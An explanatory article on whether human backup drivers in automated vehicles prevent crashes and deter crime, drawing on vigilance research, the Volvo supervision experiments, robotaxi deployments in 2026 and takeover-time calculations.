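# Human backup drivers in automated vehicles: do they prevent crashes, and do they deter crime?

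## Who the backup driver is and what the job involves

An automated vehicle is a car, shuttle or truck whose software can steer, accelerate and brake for all or part of a trip. When a company tests such a vehicle on public roads, it normally puts a trained employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software makes a mistake. Companies call this backup driver a safety driver, test driver, vehicle operator or autonomous specialist.

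People disagree about whether the backup driver should stay once the software drives well. Unions and some legislators want a person on board permanently. In Minneapolis, a proposal to require human safety monitors in robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) has run into setbacks, according to *Robotaxi Service Expansion* (2026). The companies would rather remove the person, on the argument that one adds little if the software already drives well. Waymo, the largest American operator, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026).

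Those are Waymo's own numbers, and they compare its software with ordinary drivers. The dispute is about how the software alone compares with the same software when somebody is watching it. A good result against ordinary drivers is fairly weak evidence about that.

Waymo, the American company with the most driverless miles, also still uses backup drivers where its software has fallen short. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after several drove into active construction zones. Waymo said it would keep testing there with specialists behind the wheel, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

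### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2, 3 and 4 are relevant here. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the software does all the driving within set conditions, such as a motorway in dry weather. The person may look away but must take over when the car prompts them to. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within its set conditions and also handles its own failures, for example by pulling over and stopping, so nobody in the car has to be ready to take over.

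A Level 4 car under test has a backup driver because the level describes what the engineers designed the car to do, and a prototype may fall short of its design. The company drives the prototype in real traffic to find out whether it does, and until the company knows, the backup driver has to catch the car's mistakes. In practice, this is the job of a Level 2 driver, who must watch constantly with no guarantee of a warning.

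The automation level reported for a car model can vary. Electrek reported that Tesla itself certified its Texas robotaxis as Level 4. But crash reports for Tesla's two-seat Cybercab listed the model as Level 4 when it ran driverless and Level 2 when a test driver sat at the wheel, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

A company's reported crashes can rise because its backup driver changes seats. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies, under its Standing General Order, to report crashes in which automated driving or Level 2 assistance was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. That window includes crashes that happen just after a person grabs the wheel, which is useful for judging backup drivers. But companies must report more for automated driving systems than for Level 2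 systems, so a robotaxi company has to report minor scrapes that a Level 2 manufacturer can leave out. When Tesla moved its supervisor in Austin from the driver's seat to the passenger seat in 2025, the service counted as a higher level of automation and new reporting duties followed, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*.

### Who sits where, and what they can do

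People tend to use "human oversight" for four different jobs. A good test of the difference between them is what a person in each job can do in two seconds, the time a car at 30 miles per hour takes to travel about 27 metres.

| Role | Place and controls | Duty | What the person can do in two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup driver | Driver's seat, with steering wheel and pedals | Watch continuously and take over | Brake hard or swerve, if already watching |
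| Onboard attendant | Passenger seat or shuttle cabin, usually with a stop button | Watch, help riders, halt the vehicle | Press the button, but not steer around anything |
| Remote assistant | A desk elsewhere, with video and a map | Answer the software's queries or suggest a route while the software keeps driving | Almost nothing: the video may not be open yet |
| Remote driver | A desk elsewhere, with driving controls | Steer and brake over a mobile network | Brake, if already connected and watching, minus the delay on the link |

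Tesla has used nearly all of these. Its Austin service opened in June 2025 with a safety operator in the front passenger seat to intervene when needed, according to Geo News in *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. The pedals were on the other side of the car, so even a well-trained operator could not easily reach them. In January 2026 Tesla began rides with no monitor inside, and observers saw a chase car following. Staff in a chase car can see trouble coming but have no pedal to brake the car in front.

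A person may still drive a "driverless" car remotely. Tesla's published crash count includes collisions in which a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control of it, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). A remote driver could do some of a backup driver's job, but only while the connection holds and only for a car the person is watching at the time.

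### A shift in the driver's seat

A backup driver typically drives the car to the test area manually, switches on the software, and then spends most of the shift watching the road, with their hands on or near the wheel and a foot near the brake. A screen shows the objects the sensors have detected and the path the software is about to take. Some companies add a second employee in the passenger seat to read the screen and log events so the driver doesn't have to look down. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

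Backup drivers sometimes take over because the car alerts them that a sensor has failed or that it is about to leave the conditions it was built for. Sometimes they follow a standing instruction, such as to drive by hand past an accident scene. Otherwise they must decide for themselves when to take over. This is difficult because the software may be wrong without any sign of it, which engineers call a silent failure.

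In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, CBS News reported. Software that does not recognise a closure will not raise an alert about it. One rider, Elliot Slade, told the broadcaster that he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance when his car sped up. A backup driver would have had the same view and could have braked.

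Any switch from automated to manual driving is a disengagement, whether the person or the system starts it. The number of disengagements combines very different events, though companies and journalists often use it to measure how good the software is. It includes both a driver braking just before hitting a cyclist and a driver taking the wheel to park at the depot. Under its testing rules, California has traditionally asked companies to report only disengagements that followed a failure of the technology or were needed for safety. This excludes parking at the depot, but companies still decide which of their drivers' interventions were necessary. A low count might reflect good software, easy roads or a driver who is slow to intervene.

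How often would a backup driver have something serious to prevent? With a mature system, hardly ever. At Waymo's reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a person who supervised 100 miles a day would go about 15,000 shifts between injury crashes, or roughly sixty years of full-time work. (Near misses and minor knocks come more often, and so do failures in an early prototype.)

### Two claims

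One of the two arguments for keeping a person on board is that the person prevents crashes. To do this, the backup driver has to notice that something is wrong, decide that the software won't correct it, and act in time. They also have to avoid harmful takeovers, in which the driver causes a crash that the software would have avoided.

At a freeway closure, the backup driver must first see the cones and realise that the car is not slowing for them. The driver must then decide whether to step in, which can be hard because the software may be about to brake, and a driver who steps in at every doubt will never learn what it would have done. Finally, the driver must brake or change lanes while there is still road left. A driver who brakes too hard in fast traffic may get hit from behind.

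The steps multiply. Suppose that the software makes F errors per million miles that would each end in a crash, that the driver gets through noticing, deciding and acting with probabilities n, d and a (each given success at the step before), and that harmful takeovers cause H crashes over the same distance. Then:

crashes prevented, on balance = F × n × d × a − H

In an invented example, each step succeeds nine times in ten, so the driver stops about 73% of the crashes. With F at 10 and H at 0.5, the driver prevents a net of nearly 7 crashes per million miles. If better software lowers F to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the driver prevents 0.36 crashes and causes 0.5, so the car would be slightly safer without the driver. In practice, harmful takeovers would probably become rarer too, because drivers would have fewer reasons to step in. The driver's net benefit then depends on whether these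 takeovers fall as fast as the software's errors do, and whether n stays high when there is almost nothing to notice.

A company's safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "this car is safe enough to test on these streets", into smaller claims that can be checked, for example by measuring how quickly drivers brake in trials. When a backup driver is on board, the argument can rely on that person. Without one, it has to rely entirely on the software and any remote staff, and supervised miles are imperfect evidence that these are safe enough on their own. Understanding Robots notes in *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* that a car's performance with safety drivers won't necessarily predict its performance without them, and treats supervised testing as a step towards driverless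 operation.

The other claim is that staff on board deter crime, meaning vandalism of the vehicle and assaults on the people in it. Criminologists use the term capable guardian for a person or device whose presence makes an offence less likely. Deterrence requires none of the four steps above. An attendant with no controls might deter a vandal as well as a backup driver does, and someone who is excellent at emergency braking might deter nobody. People who want staff on board often make both claims at once, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

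### Who still carries staff in late 2026

Companies usually remove the backup driver in stages. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro began testing their joint robotaxi with a driver behind the wheel in December 2025 and got a California permit for driverless testing in May 2026. They have since started tests in the San Francisco Bay Area with the driver's seat empty, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Employees are due to ride next, followed by the public in early 2027.

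Waymo, the company furthest along, operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state figures reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its backup drivers now work mainly where the company is testing, on California's freeways and in cities where it has not yet opened service. In Madrid, where Waymo plans to arrive in 2027, the first cars will have drivers who map the streets, El Español reports.

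Tesla's cars carry riders with no staff on board in Texas and Florida, but with a safety supervisor in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). The difference is largely due to permits. As of February 2026, Tesla had not applied for the permits California requires for driverless testing or service, EVXL reported in *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

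Tesla's mileage figures need care for the same reason. Tesla Mag found that the company counted 3.1 million miles with no safety employee on board between January 22 and October 18, 2026, and that its live counter showed about 3.6 million by October 25. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not determine whether that total included supervised driving. It seems more likely that the total includes miles with staff in the car than that the fleet nearly tripled its driverless mileage in under six weeks.

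Zoox, which Amazon owns, has a passenger vehicle that cannot have a backup driver because its seats face each other and it has no steering wheel or pedals. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) that the company has tested around Los Angeles in converted Toyota SUVs that will never carry paying riders. Part of Zoox's evidence therefore comes from a different vehicle. Zoox serves the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas, but only employees and their friends and families in Santa Monica. Popa (2026) reports in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* that in July 2026 the company won the first federal exemption to charge for rides in a robotaxi without a steering wheel, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox still has only about 100 vehicles, according to La Nación's *Llegan a las calles autos sin asiento para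 el conductor*.

Baidu said in early 2025 that its Apollo Go robotaxis had gone fully driverless across mainland China. This claim comes from the company and is nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence of how Apollo Go staffs its cars now.

Automated trucks are at an earlier stage. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora, which develops them, plans to put another 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026. To help with this, federal regulators have let companies with Level 4 trucks use warning beacons on the cab when a truck stops on the shoulder, instead of the warning triangles a driver would normally climb down and set out. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objected to what it saw as a relaxation of safety standards.

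## Why attention lapses and what keeps it up

A backup driver can prevent a crash only if they notice that the software has gone wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators were searching for German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review that applies the research to tank crews.

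### Watching for rare events

The Royal Air Force asked a psychologist, Norman Mackworth, to study lapses in attention. In the clock test he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move in regular steps and had to report the rare occasions when it took a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly until the end. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later experiments have mostly found the same curve. At least half of the loss usually happens in the first 15 minutes.

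Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the argument back to the early 1960s. Perhaps people get worse at telling a signal from the background. Or perhaps they see it as well as before but want more evidence before they report it. Signal detection theory separates these by counting false alarms as well as hits. In its standard form, a person's sensitivity is

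d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

For a backup driver, a hit is taking over when the software is failing, and a false alarm is taking over when it is working properly. Suppose a driver catches 84% of failures and takes over needlessly in 2.3% of the moments that look doubtful but are harmless. Then d′, the z-score of the hit rate minus that of the false-alarm rate, is 1 − (−2), or 3. An hour later, the driver can tell failures from harmless moments just as well but is more reluctant to take over. Hits might fall to 69% and false alarms to 0.6%, so d′ would be 0.5 − (−2.5), which is still 3. The driver would then miss 31% of failures, up from 16%.

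In many experiments the decrement looks like this growing reluctance, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop watching for a while because they look away or start thinking about something else. The remedy depends on the cause, since a camera can detect that a driver is looking away but not that a driver has become slower to believe that anything is wrong.

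It isn't clear how well experiments in which people watch a clock face predict attention on a street. In some experiments, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once missed many signals, but their performance declined little or not at all over several hours. A backup driver's attention may therefore decline less in a busy city than on an empty road. Hemmerich and colleagues' example of a vigilance task is driving down a long, straight highway with little traffic, which fairly describes supervising an automated truck.

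On the other hand, several classic experiments gave people about 30 signals an hour, while a backup driver in a mature robotaxi might wait years for a serious one. People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer, so the laboratory results could well overstate how reliably backup drivers notice serious problems.

### Trust in a machine that works

Automation can cause problems besides boredom. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that it tends to undermine the person who is supposed to back it up. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, including emergencies. Because operators no longer run the plant by hand, they get worse at it and have less sense of what the plant is doing at the moment. But they normally have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than before.

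Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training operators.

She went further and said that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. This seems to overstate Mackworth's findings, since his observers got somewhat worse but still caught many of the signals. Her argument about skills doesn't depend on this claim, though.

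Automation complacency means that a person checks a machine less because it has been reliable so far. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research in 2010, described it in terms of how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks will spend less time on the one that never seems to need them. Unlike the vigilance decrement, complacency may persist after a rest, because a driver who returns from a break is fresher but still has the car's good record as a reason to check it less.

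Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies, mostly from process control and aviation, in a 2013 meta-analysis. As *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) summarises it, more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed. This could be a good trade in many jobs, but it is a bad one for a backup driver, because the software does the routine work and the person is there only to recover when it fails.

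### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

Victor and colleagues, who worked at Volvo Cars, tested 106 of the company's employees on a track in Sweden. They excluded test drivers and anyone who worked on automated driving. Each participant sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo that steered and kept its distance by itself for half an hour, behind a lead car doing up to 70 km/h. Participants knew that they had to supervise it and that they could steer or brake at any time. Then the lead car swerved around an obstacle in the lane, which was either a full garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a car. The participant had about three seconds, or 60 metres, to respond. (The obstacle had also been briefly visible on a curve more than ten seconds earlier.)

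The first experiment tested how people would behave with nothing to remind them to watch the road. The 30 participants got brief instructions, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch. The longest glance, at the middle of the steering wheel, lasted nearly 40 seconds. One participant was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. After the car had stopped, this participant was asked to press the brake but pressed the accelerator instead.

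The other 76 people had to avoid the obstacle themselves. They got a warning whenever they looked away for too long. Sixteen had read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility. The other 60 had half an hour of training, which explained that the car did not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle.

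Many of the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle beforehand. The five who hit the garbage bag after reading the manual all had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds, but none had their hands on the wheel. One explained, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) timed each driver's reactions in recordings of the same 76 drives. Those who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. About 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

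Someone driving by hand who sees a bag in the road generally knows they have to avoid it, because nobody else will. A person supervising software also has to predict what the software will do. If they expect it to brake, waiting seems sensible, and by the time they realize they were wrong, it may be too late to avoid the bag. In the earlier formula, a driver can have a high chance of noticing (n) and still fail at deciding (d).

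Some of the 16 people who crashed in the third experiment were probably inattentive as well as too trusting. Of those 16, 38% glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle.

The role of trust is also slightly uncertain, because the researchers asked about it after the event. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and the others rated it at 3.8. Nobody with low trust crashed. But people who have just driven into a garbage bag may report high trust because it explains what they did.

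I would be wary of using 28% as the failure rate of a backup driver.

The experiments show that a driver who looks attentive may still not be ready to act. But no group drove by hand, so it's unclear how many people would have hit the bag without automation. The track also had no other traffic, the obstacles were soft, and some participants said they knew hitting one probably wouldn't be dangerous.

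### On public roads and in simulators

Drivers have better reasons to watch the road in real traffic. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed video of 12 ordinary drivers who each spent about 40 minutes on English public roads in a Tesla using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Eleven took their hands off the wheel for at least a minute at some point, but these spells totalled only about 22 minutes in roughly eight hours of driving, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel may still be watching the road. The drivers were also switching Autopilot on and off for another experiment, which probably kept them more involved than usual.

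Four of the 12 drivers lost track of whether Autopilot was on, a more worrying result for backup drivers. One wanted to see if the car would leave the main road by itself and held his or her hands just off the wheel, ready to step in. A light touch had already switched Autopilot off, so for a moment nobody was steering. This driver was alert and interested, and someone watching only the cabin video might have thought he or she was supervising the car very well.

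Simulator work also suggests that people supervising a car tend to see hazards and then wait to respond. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers who supervised the car first responded to hazards later than those who drove by hand, though there was little sign that they had looked at the hazards later. Most of the manual drivers acted before the situation became urgent.

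Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had people take over driving in a simulator for either a pedestrian or a crash scene, sometimes while holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the extra task did, and pedestrians led to longer and less consistent manoeuvres. A company that tests its backup drivers on only one kind of hazard could therefore misjudge how good they are.

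### Are professionals any better?

Victor and colleagues excluded test drivers from their experiments, and Banks and colleagues also used ordinary drivers, so it is unclear how much their findings apply to people who supervise prototypes for a living.

Professionals probably stay more attentive. Their employer pays them to watch, can ban phones and can fire them. They also know that the car is a prototype, and a driver who has already corrected it twice that morning is less likely to assume that it will steer around a bag in the road.

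But professionals also do the job for hours a day, for months. Victor and colleagues' participants came to trust the car within 30 minutes, and a backup driver may go thousands of miles without seeing a serious mistake. In other fields, expertise hasn't prevented lapses either. The wartime radar operators were trained, yet their attention still lapsed, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts become complacent too and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. Most likely, professionals have a clear advantage in an early prototype, where frequent errors keep them suspicious, but it shrinks as the software improves.

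To settle this, researchers would need to know what share of software errors professional backup drivers catch, and how that share varies with time into the shift and the reliability of the software. It can't be calculated from disengagement counts, which record the times a driver stepped in but leave out errors that the driver missed and that happened to end harmlessly. A company with cabin video and full driving logs could look for those missed errors, and publishing the results would be more informative than another disengagement total.

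Several bodies have published guidance on backup drivers. SAE International's J3018 covers the safe testing of prototype automated vehicles on public roads. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, has a best practice for selecting, training and overseeing backup drivers, and the British standards body BSI has a guide to safety operators in trials, PAS 1884. These documents describe what a careful company should do, but only measurement can show whether a particular driver will notice a particular failure.

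### Crews and shifts

Besides reading the screen and logging events, a second crew member can notice when the driver has stopped paying attention. Banks and colleagues recorded one case in which a driver missed a visual warning to hold the wheel and was confused by the alarm that followed 15 seconds later. The safety driver in the passenger seat told the driver what to do, and the driver's hands were back on the wheel two seconds after the alarm.

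One case is weak evidence, and company alone doesn't keep people awake. The Volvo participant who fell asleep had two staff members in the car, who asked about every six minutes how sleepy the participant was. But they were there to run an experiment and otherwise kept quiet, so a crew member whose job is to watch the driver should do better. Two people may also each assume that the other is paying attention. Azimi and colleagues' results suggest that chatting does less harm than one might fear, at least in a simulator.

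Cutting the test crew from two people to one, as Uber did before the Tempe crash, saves money, since a second person roughly doubles the wages for each mile of testing. A second person is easiest to justify in a new city or with new software, when problems are most likely and there is the most to record.

Limits on working hours address tiredness but do little about the vigilance decrement. If much of the loss of attention comes in the first half hour, cutting a shift from eight hours to six leaves most of that loss in place. Breaks within the shift are more promising. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe another early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing of reactions.

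A backup driver can't look away for 30 seconds in traffic, but a two-person crew can pull over and swap seats. The driver could also switch the software off and drive by hand for a while, which would interrupt the monitoring and keep their driving skills fresh. Bainbridge made a similar suggestion, that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. A company would lose some automated miles, which seems a minor drawback.

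A drawback of swapping drivers is that a relief driver who has just arrived from the depot won't know how the software has been behaving that day, unlike one who has been watching from the passenger seat. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

### Cameras and alerts

Software can compare where the driver is looking with what the car's sensors detect outside. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, built in Sydney. An infrared camera in the cabin measured which way the driver's head was turned, while cameras and laser sensors located nearby cars and pedestrians. The program calculated what share of these cars and pedestrians the driver had faced, giving half weight to those at the edge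 of the driver's view.

Seven people acting as safety drivers drove 25 laps in total, and the analysis concentrated on a busy T-junction. The program rated attention as low on 10 of the 25 laps, but this is not an estimate of how often backup drivers are inattentive. Its clustering method splits the data into however many groups the researcher asks for, so some laps were bound to be rated low. It also tracked the head rather than the eyes, and did not try to detect drowsiness. The researchers did not test whether people on the low-rated laps would have been worse at catching a software error, which is what a company would most want to know.

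In the Volvo experiments, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) used the behaviour of 54 participants during a drive to predict who would crash at the end of it. Their paper, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, links three patterns to a higher risk: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at the centre of it, and being slow to look back after a reminder. Looking at the road too little was the most common, and appeared in 70% of those who crashed. A camera can therefore identify some of the drivers who are likely to fail, including some who seem to be watching closely. It is unknown whether the same patterns would predict crashes among professionals after months in the job.

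Alerts that use the same information are good at bringing the driver's eyes back to the road. In the Volvo experiments, the typical share of off-road glances that lasted over two seconds was 11.3% in the first group and 7.0% in the second, which had reminders. Nobody in the second group looked away for more than eight seconds. That group also had fuller instructions, so the reminders may not explain all of the difference. Sound seems to be important. In the Southampton study, drivers let seven of the 20 visual warnings continue until the alarm sounded, and the alarm then worked in most cases.

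However, this kind of alert responds to the driver's eyes or hands, and the 28% who crashed did so despite it. Requiring hands on the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 people under that rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Hand checks can also lead drivers to switch Autopilot off by accident. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on interviews with Tesla drivers, one driver said this was hard to avoid when proving to the car that their hands were on the wheel.

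### Training and planted failures

Telling people about the software's limits has not helped much. In the Volvo experiments, 31% of those who had read the manual crashed, compared with 27% of those who had the half-hour training, but the groups were too small for that difference to be meaningful. Half an hour of faultless driving by the software seems to have influenced people more than what the instructors had told them.

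Bainbridge argued that people remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also practise it. There is some laboratory evidence that practice helps. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people who had several hundred practice trials, until the task became automatic, kept up their performance for the whole session. In other experiments, people trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. These results suggest training backup drivers on a closed track, in a car that fails often and in different ways, so that stepping in becomes a habit.

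Planted failures are meant to apply this during the working day. A company would occasionally create an error on purpose and see if the driver caught it. Signals would become more frequent, which helps detection, and the company could measure n and d directly. Planting errors in live traffic would put other people at risk, so the obvious places are a test track and a simulator. A harmless fault message on the car's screen would be safe anywhere, but it would only test whether the driver was watching the screen.

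Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise the failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. This objection is stronger for a chemical plant than for a prototype car, where the company wants the backup driver to distrust the software somewhat. But a driver who expects artificial failures will also step in more often when the software is working properly, and some of those takeovers could be harmful.

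The second Volvo experiment included something close to a planted failure. Fifteen minutes before reaching the garbage bag, the car drifted slowly into the next lane. Six of the 16 participants did nothing about it, and five of the 16 later hit the bag, so the drift gave no obvious protection. But if the participant didn't intervene, the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds, which may have taught participants that they didn't need to act. Mackworth's observers did better when they got feedback, so a planted failure would probably work better if drivers learned immediately that they had missed it.

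## How long a takeover takes and how far the vehicle travels

A backup driver who notices a software error needs time to respond, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. At 40 mph it travels about 18 metres every second.

A takeover has roughly five stages. The driver must see the hazard, understand that the car isn't dealing with it, choose whether to brake or steer, move their hands and feet, and regain steady control of the vehicle. The stages overlap, since a driver may grab the wheel before deciding whether to brake or steer.

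Most experiments measure only part of a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. That input is usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Takeover time does not measure how well the person drives afterwards.

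Moving the hands and feet into position seems to be the most predictable stage of a takeover. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time this took hardly varied between situations. Takeover time varied more with traffic. In one simulator experiment they tabulate, younger drivers with no other task took over in 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic, presumably because dense traffic gave them more to understand and more options to rule out. A phone conversation added at most 0.4 seconds.

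### Stopping distance

How quick does a backup driver need to be? The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the driver's response time and a is the rate at which it brakes. Suppose that the car is doing 40 mph (17.9 m/s), that it can brake at 7 m/s², and that a hazard appears 45 metres ahead. The braking itself takes 22.9 metres. If the driver responds in one second, the car travels another 17.9 metres first and stops after about 41 metres.

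If the driver starts braking before the hazard but too late to stop, the car hits it at √(v² − 2a(D − vt)), where v is the car's initial speed, a is its braking deceleration, t is the takeover time and D is the initial distance to the hazard, 45 metres.

| Response time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 18 m | Stops after 41 m |
| 1.5 s | 27 m | Hits the hazard at 18 mph |
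| 2.0 s | 36 m | Hits the hazard at 31 mph |
| 2.5 s | 45 m | Hits the hazard at almost 40 mph |

To stop before the hazard, the driver must start braking within about 1.2 seconds. A driver who starts 0.3 seconds too late hits it at 18 mph, because a car that brakes steadily loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

Speed affects stopping distance at least as much as the driver's reaction time does. At 25 mph, a driver who took 2.5 seconds to start braking would stop after about 37 metres. At 65 mph, braking alone takes 60 metres, so no driver could stop for a hazard closer than that.

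Steering can sometimes avoid a crash when braking can't. If the car has to move 2 metres sideways, a hard swerve with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels about 16 metres along the road. On this rough calculation, a driver who responds after 1.5 seconds could still miss the hazard if the next lane is empty. But the driver would need to know that it is empty, and checking takes time.

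### Takeovers after a request

The longest takeover times come from experiments with no emergency. In one, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume manual driving. Even with no other task to distract them, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *We're making driverless cars safer* (2017). A car at 40 mph travels 460 metres in 25.7 seconds. Stanton sensibly concludes that manufacturers should design for the full range of drivers rather than the average. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how fast someone can brake for a pedestrian.

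In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that the average takeover time in a study ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. In the example above, the car reaches the hazard after 2.5 seconds, so a driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond would hit it before braking.

However, drivers generally take over more slowly in experiments that give them more time to do so. Liang and colleagues use the term time budget for the time between the request and the point where the software can no longer handle the situation. Researchers recommend budgets of about 5 to 15 seconds, far more than the 2.5 seconds in the example. A minority of drivers also take much longer than the average to take over.

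People take over well when they have enough notice. In *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested 17 Volvo employees on a track, in a car that a hidden driver was steering from the back seat. The participants played a game on a tablet until the car asked them to take over, about 9 to 11 seconds before it reached a narrow path between traffic cones. All of them switched the automation off well before the cones, and nobody crashed. They began to steer no later than they had when driving manually.

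Participants in such experiments usually know that they will be asked to take over. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, measured an average response of 2.63 seconds among people who knew what to expect. To estimate the response to a surprise, they multiplied this by 1.35, a correction factor from earlier work, and got 3.55 seconds. They did not measure the 3.55 seconds directly, so its accuracy depends on the correction factor.

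It is also unclear how well simulator results apply to real roads. The University of Southampton reports similar response times in both settings, but other researchers cite work from the same group as evidence that drivers respond faster on the road.

Unlike these participants, a backup driver is already watching the road, with hands and feet near the controls, and doesn't have to put down a tablet. But when the software fails silently, the driver gets no request to take over. Takeover time then runs from the moment the hazard or the error becomes visible, and includes the time the driver needs to realize that they must act.

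### Failures without a warning

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a simulated car as it steered itself round a bend. In every 15-second trial the steering developed a trivial or severe error, and the participant had to pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over.

People responded more slowly to smaller errors. If T is the time the car would take to leave its lane with nobody intervening, the average response time in the researchers' model is

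response time ≈ 0.64T − 0.33 seconds

When an error put the car 2.5 seconds from leaving its lane, people took about 1.3 seconds to respond, which left 1.2 seconds. When a subtler error put it 5 seconds away, they took about 2.9 seconds, which left 2.1 seconds. They responded later to the subtler error but had more time left.

The participants left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But they knew that an error was likely within seconds, whereas a backup driver may wait months for one. Even so, Mole and colleagues' model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in simulations of plausible failures, because response times varied so much.

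About 61% of this variation was between trials by the same person, and about 35% was between people. This limits how much a company can gain by hiring drivers with quick reactions, since the same driver may be fast in the morning and slow in the afternoon.

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, tested 30 drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. Each of them experienced 12 failures, in which the automation switched off with a tiny movement of the steering wheel and no warning beyond a changed icon on the dashboard. Drivers who only had to watch the road and read out roadside signs took about 1.5 seconds to respond. When they also had to play a game on a touchscreen, they took about 2.2 seconds. (The paper prints these two averages the wrong way round, judging by its own conclusions.)

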